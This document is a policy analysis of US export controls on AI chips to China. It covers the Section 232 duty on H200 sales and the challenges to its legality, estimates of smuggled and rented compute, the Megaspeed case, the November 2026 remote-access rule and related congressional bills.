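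The import duty gives the government a better argument. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The law is unusually permissive because the government does not have to prove that the imports have harmed American companies. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld import fees on oil under the same law. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) places the duty on chips as they arrive, wherever they go next. Customs collects it, so BIS charges no fee, and the importer owes the money even if BIS later refuses the licence.

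The duty can also apply to chips that stay in the United States. Its exception for American data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A smaller data centre might have to pay unless it qualified for another exception, such as the one for start-ups.

Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, call the arrangement "an unconstitutional export tax system" in a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They argue that Trump used Section 232, which Congress wrote to deal with dangerous imports, to approve exports that put Americans at risk.

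The duty's design supports them. The exceptions cover most American uses, and Hsiao reports that imports of processing units in the first half of 2026 largely escaped the duty. The duty also applies to only two very narrow technical ranges, one that fits the H200 and one that fits AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its slower memory puts it outside both ranges. BIS could license an H100 for China under the January rule, and the importer would owe no duty. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) likewise concludes that the duty appears to implement Trump's December announcement.

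The official justification also fits these chips poorly. According to the proclamation, the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and relies on foreign suppliers for the rest. But an H200 that passes through an American laboratory on its way to China does not add to that reliance.

A court would have to decide whether the form of the charge matters more than its effect. The critics have the better argument about its effect, but judges have usually given presidents wide freedom under Section 232. The question may be slow to reach a court because Nvidia, an obvious plaintiff, has good reason to avoid a fight with the government that approves its licences.

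Congress could act sooner. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could ban revenue sharing in return for licences, or allow BIS to charge for licences. A new law could remove the statutory ban on licence fees, but it could not authorise a tax on exports.

### What if the chip came from Arizona?

The proclamation applies to "imported products" and does not discuss chips made in the United States, so Nvidia could apparently send China an identical H200 made entirely in Arizona without paying the duty. The chip would still need a BIS licence and an American laboratory test, and the sale would have to stay within the 50 percent cap.

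For a $25,000 chip, the saving would be $6,250. Making the logic die in Arizona might add 2 percent to the price, as in the earlier example, or $500. American packaging and memory would add more, but the duty could still make an American plant the cheaper place to produce for China. This would give companies a reason to move production, as the administration says it wants, but it would also use scarce American capacity to serve Chinese buyers.

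The incentive has little effect today. A chip avoids the duty only if the entire manufacturing process takes place in the United States. If TSMC made the die in Phoenix and packaged it in Taiwan, the finished chip would be subject to the duty as an import when it came back. By the time American plants can do all the work, the H200 will probably be too old to matter, but the same issue would arise with any newer chip the government licensed this way.

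Moving production to the United States would also end the government's revenue from these sales. To keep a 25 percent share of sales from an Arizona plant, it would have to charge for exporting goods made in an American state, the clearest example of the export taxes the Constitution forbids. The arrangement therefore raises money only while the chips come from abroad, which is in tension with a policy of paying companies to make them at home.

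### The case for limited sales

Trump said the new policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also argued that export controls should change as technology does.

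On this view, the H200 is old enough to sell because American companies now have Blackwell chips. Nvidia earns money that would otherwise go to a Chinese competitor, while the conditions protect American customers and keep the chips away from the military. BIS also learns through licensing who is buying the chips and which cloud customers will use them, and it would learn much less if the same companies bought through smugglers.

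Nvidia benefits modestly. If all 879,000 approved chips sold for $25,000 each, sales would total about $22 billion, less than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter alone, and AMD would receive part of that. The claim about manufacturing is even weaker, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

The sales may also reduce American supply. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which contain 3.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, sat unused while American customers were waiting for AI chips. Unless Nvidia had spare H200s that no American customer wanted, it made these chips with capacity that could have gone into newer ones. BIS relies on the applicant to certify that its sales will not divert capacity in this way, although it says it will routinely check.

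### Security as something to sell

Former US officials, however, worried that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions after years of refusing to negotiate with China on those terms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Paying the government $6,250 on an H200 does not reduce any help the chip would give the Chinese military, and if the sale is harmless, there is no security reason for the charge. A charge could make sense as compensation for a small risk, since a sale that caused $5,000 of harm and raised $6,250 would leave the public better off. But the government has not tied the 25 percent to any estimate of harm, and it charges the same rate whether the buyer is a carmaker or a large cloud company.

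Revenue alone is unlikely to drive licensing decisions. Every 100,000 chips sold at $25,000 each would raise $625 million, a tiny sum for the federal government. The greater danger is that officials come to see licences as something to bargain with. In February 2026, BIS circulated a draft rule under which it would have considered foreign investment in American data centres when licensing exports of 200,000 chips or more. It withdrew the draft in March, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly already promised investments as part of the terms for getting their own chips.

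Some officials continued to raise security questions under the new policy. The Financial Times reported in February that the State Department had complicated the H200 review by asking for confirmation that China's military would not use the chips. BIS approved far fewer chips than companies requested.

### The congressional inquiry

Wyden and Neal opened their investigation on 12 November 2026. They told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to preserve all records of the Section 232 case, Nvidia's licence applications and the department's contacts with Huang and the company.

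Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee, raises concerns beyond the tax question. It cites reports in The New York Times that American intelligence officials had identified as an intelligence asset a Chinese executive in a close relationship with Huang. Lutnick and Trump had reportedly been briefed on this, and Trump had reportedly learned of the relationship before he approved the H200 sales. The letter also says that Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million towards Trump's personal priorities, including a White House ballroom, before the approval. It also cites reports that some of the approved Chinese buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses.

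These are grounds for an investigation, not proof that money or foreign influence secured the licences. The order of events is consistent with a corrupt bargain, but also with an administration that already wanted the sales for the reasons it gave. The department's internal records could help distinguish the two, especially if they show what officials knew about the buyers and whether anyone overruled a security objection. As members of the minority, Wyden and Neal could ask for those records but could not subpoena them on their own.

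Republicans were asking questions too. Mast released the licence records a week after the letter, and in the first three days of December lawmakers privately interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about H200 and H20 shipments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said afterwards that both would face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

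## Are the limits on China's access holding?

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, but a large part of what it does have comes from chips that American rules do not allow it to buy. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of the total, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

### Buying, smuggling and renting

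A Chinese company can buy restricted chips under an American licence or buy smuggled ones. It can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over a network, which is called remote access. Until November 2026, renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

Licensed purchases have added little so far. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

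The other two routes have supplied much more. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). Quantities are in H100-equivalents, based on the chips' 8-bit speed.

| Where China's computing power comes from | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | about 1.2 million | – |
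| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | about 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |

The first two rows run to the end of 2025, and the rental figure dates from May 2026. Together they come to about 2.5 million. Two analysts working separately for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both arrived at about 2.8 million, one by adding up supply and the other by estimating demand. The second analyst warned that both estimates could still be wrong.

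### How to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from two directions. It first collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false claims, failed deliveries and cases that nobody had discovered:

**Smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects**

If half of the alleged chips reached China, the total number smuggled depends on how much smuggling investigators and journalists detect. The total is 1.4 million if they detect 10 percent, 564,000 if they detect a quarter, and 176,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch considers that whole range of detection rates plausible, which is the main reason its estimate is so uncertain. Its middle value of about a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip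 smuggling.

The other approach estimates sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. This gave a middle estimate of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. Averaging the two sets of simulations gave 660,000.

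Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

Trade records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's cases, the difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs agencies can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, but it makes the lowest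 estimates harder to believe.

Smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a third of the computing power inside China but only about 3 percent of the world's stock. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Given the small global share, that is a fair description of smuggling's importance to Nvidia.

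### How much does China rent?

King's range for rented chips is much wider because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. The upper figure of 9 million is the number of chips available to rent worldwide, excluding those that leading American AI companies use, so China could reach it only by renting all the rest. The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists have reported. King expects the true number to be near the lower end, and ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million.

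Some of the reported deals are large. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers have reserved capacity under contracts lasting five to seven years.

### Megaspeed

The case that led Washington to act involves renting and suspected smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023. By November 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used data centres that Megaspeed supplied.

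AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. Under one contract, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposit covered roughly the full price of hardware it was only supposed to rent.

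Apex also took the business of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary as security. This is close to ownership, and since 2023 a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary has needed a licence to buy these chips. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that large prepayments are common in the data-centre business.

The evidence of smuggling is weaker. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many chips those warehouses held. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the internal records do not show any hardware reaching China.

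AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited its premises in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put it on its own "no sell" list. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS listed Apex and five related companies at the same time. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would challenge it.

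Trade data reportedly showed Nvidia hardware still going to companies linked to Megaspeed after Nvidia's cut-off. The Congressional Research Service also cites press reports that senior Commerce officials ignored warnings from intelligence agencies and pressure from other cabinet members to stop the sales. Some former officials say BIS should have listed Megaspeed early and written to Nvidia to halt its shipments. Waiting is sometimes justified because a listing can alert a company under investigation, but the June 2025 visit had already alerted Megaspeed.

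Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. In November 2026, Singapore said the United States had given it only "limited" help despite repeated requests.

### Moonshot and Tencent

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which BIS does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

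The charge combines acquiring the servers, for which Moonshot would have needed a licence, with renting them in Thailand, which would probably have been legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS began studying how Chinese companies rent chips overseas.

In September, Tencent signed a five-year lease for several data centres in Southeast Asia owned by Oracle, an American company, where it planned to train its models. Oracle reportedly cancelled the lease in November under pressure from the Trump administration. That month, Nvidia also told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers in future contracts, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

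### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November, BIS introduced a general rule on remote access, which it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before. Together with the reports of ignored warnings, this suggests that other parts of the government had lost patience with BIS.

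The table follows Morrison Foerster's account and leaves out the stricter checks on foundries.

| Subject | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Large-scale remote access | A licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power |
| Linked data centres | Sites that share resources and work as a unified whole count as one |
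| Later changes | The requirement also applies if a data centre crosses the threshold after the chips arrive |
| Existing services | Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" |
| Five added countries | A licence to send AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand |
| American companies | No five-country licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale |

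The rule also counts customers whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and it covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = **about 760 chips**

The threshold equals 95 servers with eight chips each. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 20 times the threshold even if each counted only as an H200. xAI's Colossus has 275,000 H200-equivalents, about 360 times the threshold.

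The rule will probably restrict training more than running models. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so a company cannot easily divide the work between small, separate data centres. But it could run a finished model at many unlinked sites with 700 H200s each. This fits the stated aim, since the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) is about stopping Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models.

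The exception for American companies covers only the five-country licence requirement. Oracle can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without that licence, but it would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Tencent. The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for BIS to approve their purchases.

BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first and will accept them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds linked data centres together, and that operators with many sites check whether theirs could count as one. The firm also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". The 90-day deadline is short for customers with contracts of five to seven years, although some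 expected the change. Chinese AI companies were rushing to reserve Nvidia chips abroad a week before the rule appeared, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip imports for a large middle group of countries, which were neither among 18 close American partners nor in the group that included China. Each could have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790,000,000 between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country that adopted similar export controls could have doubled its allowance.

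Companies could also have applied for approval of their data centres. Under BIS's guidance, an approved company would have received an allowance separate from its country's, but it would have had to satisfy the US government about security and its customers. The rule also required licences to send the most advanced closed AI models to some countries, but BIS revoked that requirement in November 2026.

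If each of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had counted as an H100, they would have used up more than two and a half countries' allowances. The rule might not have stopped every shipment, because Megaspeed imported some of the chips before 2025 and could have applied for approval to import the rest. But BIS would have had to examine the company before it received those remaining chips, instead of investigating afterwards.

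The Diffusion Rule drew broader objections. Governments in the middle group, which included Switzerland, resented being treated as less trustworthy than the 18 partners. American companies called the rule too restrictive, and the Trump administration said it burdened companies and stifled innovation. A country limit also blocks harmless purchases once the allowance runs out. The November rule avoids that by focusing on Chinese users and five countries, but it depends more on exporters knowing who a data centre's customers are. A dishonest operator could also move to a country outside those five.

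### Bills on remote access and chip tracking

The November rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683 and S. 3519), which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS statutory authority to control remote access, so that it would not have to stretch rules written for physical exports.

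Another bill (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705) would have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms in chips, which could include a way to check a chip's location. Such a check could have shown within days whether Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips were in China. It would not reveal who was using a chip over a network, so the two bills address different ways around the export controls. Location checks could also reduce Nvidia's sales, since Beijing was already accusing the company in 2025 of building tracking features into the H20.

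A third proposal, H.R. 5853 and S. 4883, would raise the maximum civil penalty from twice to four times the value of an illegal sale. That would help most against established companies with assets in the United States, and much less against a front company that can close quickly.

### How far behind is China?

King projects that the computing power China owns in 2026 will be less than 5 percent of the American total. The gap looks smaller, but still large, if the count includes smuggled and rented chips. Counted that way, Chinese companies had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or 16 percent of the roughly 16 million that belonged to large American cloud companies.

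Chinese AI companies seem to have a much greater shortage of chips than of data-centre buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, though both figures include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI.

Chinese developers have described the same shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower general knowledge to having less computing power for training in its December 2025 report on the model. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win support from Beijing, but their spending also suggests that chips are scarce. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300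 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier, citing the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, although the strongest American models are still some months ahead. One possible reason is that training a leading model takes only a small part of a country's chips; 2.5 million H100-equivalents would fill nine data centres the size of Colossus. Another possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing on a large scale.

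A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that export controls cannot work. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300s, as Kratsios alleged, the model shows what Chinese developers can do when they get around the controls. A chip shortage should more clearly limit how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, but outsiders find both harder to measure than a model's test scores.

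The controls caused only part of the gap in computing power. Chinese growth began to slow in late 2021, before the controls existed. American technology companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres, and the worldwide chip shortage would have left many Chinese orders unfilled even without the controls. Beijing has added its own restrictions, keeping roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips would provide nearly as much computing power as smugglers brought into China through 2025.

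### Lost sales and leaks

The case for accepting lost sales is that China ends up with less computing power, so the case weakens whenever Chinese companies get that power another way. If export controls stop legal sales of 3 million H100-equivalents, but Chinese companies get 1.3 million back through smuggling and renting, the controls deny China 1.7 million, a little over half of what the government intended.

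Nvidia's losses shrink too, because it still sold those 1.3 million chips. Leaks do more harm to companies that follow the rules, because a supplier that turns away a suspicious customer loses an order that a less careful competitor would accept. The government still has to pay for enforcement and deal with Chinese retaliation. A smuggled chip can also be worse for security than a licensed one, since nobody has checked whether the buyer works for the military.

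Washington had hardly tried to close the largest legal leak before November 2026, so the leaks don't yet justify selling more chips to China openly, as some people conclude they do. That conclusion would be reasonable if the leaks were impossible to close. Closing the largest legal one means that chipmakers and cloud companies lose Chinese customers whose business was legal. Their losses are small during a shortage, because a data centre in Malaysia that can no longer serve Alibaba should soon find another customer. If demand for AI computing fell, the same rule could leave the data centre's machines idle.
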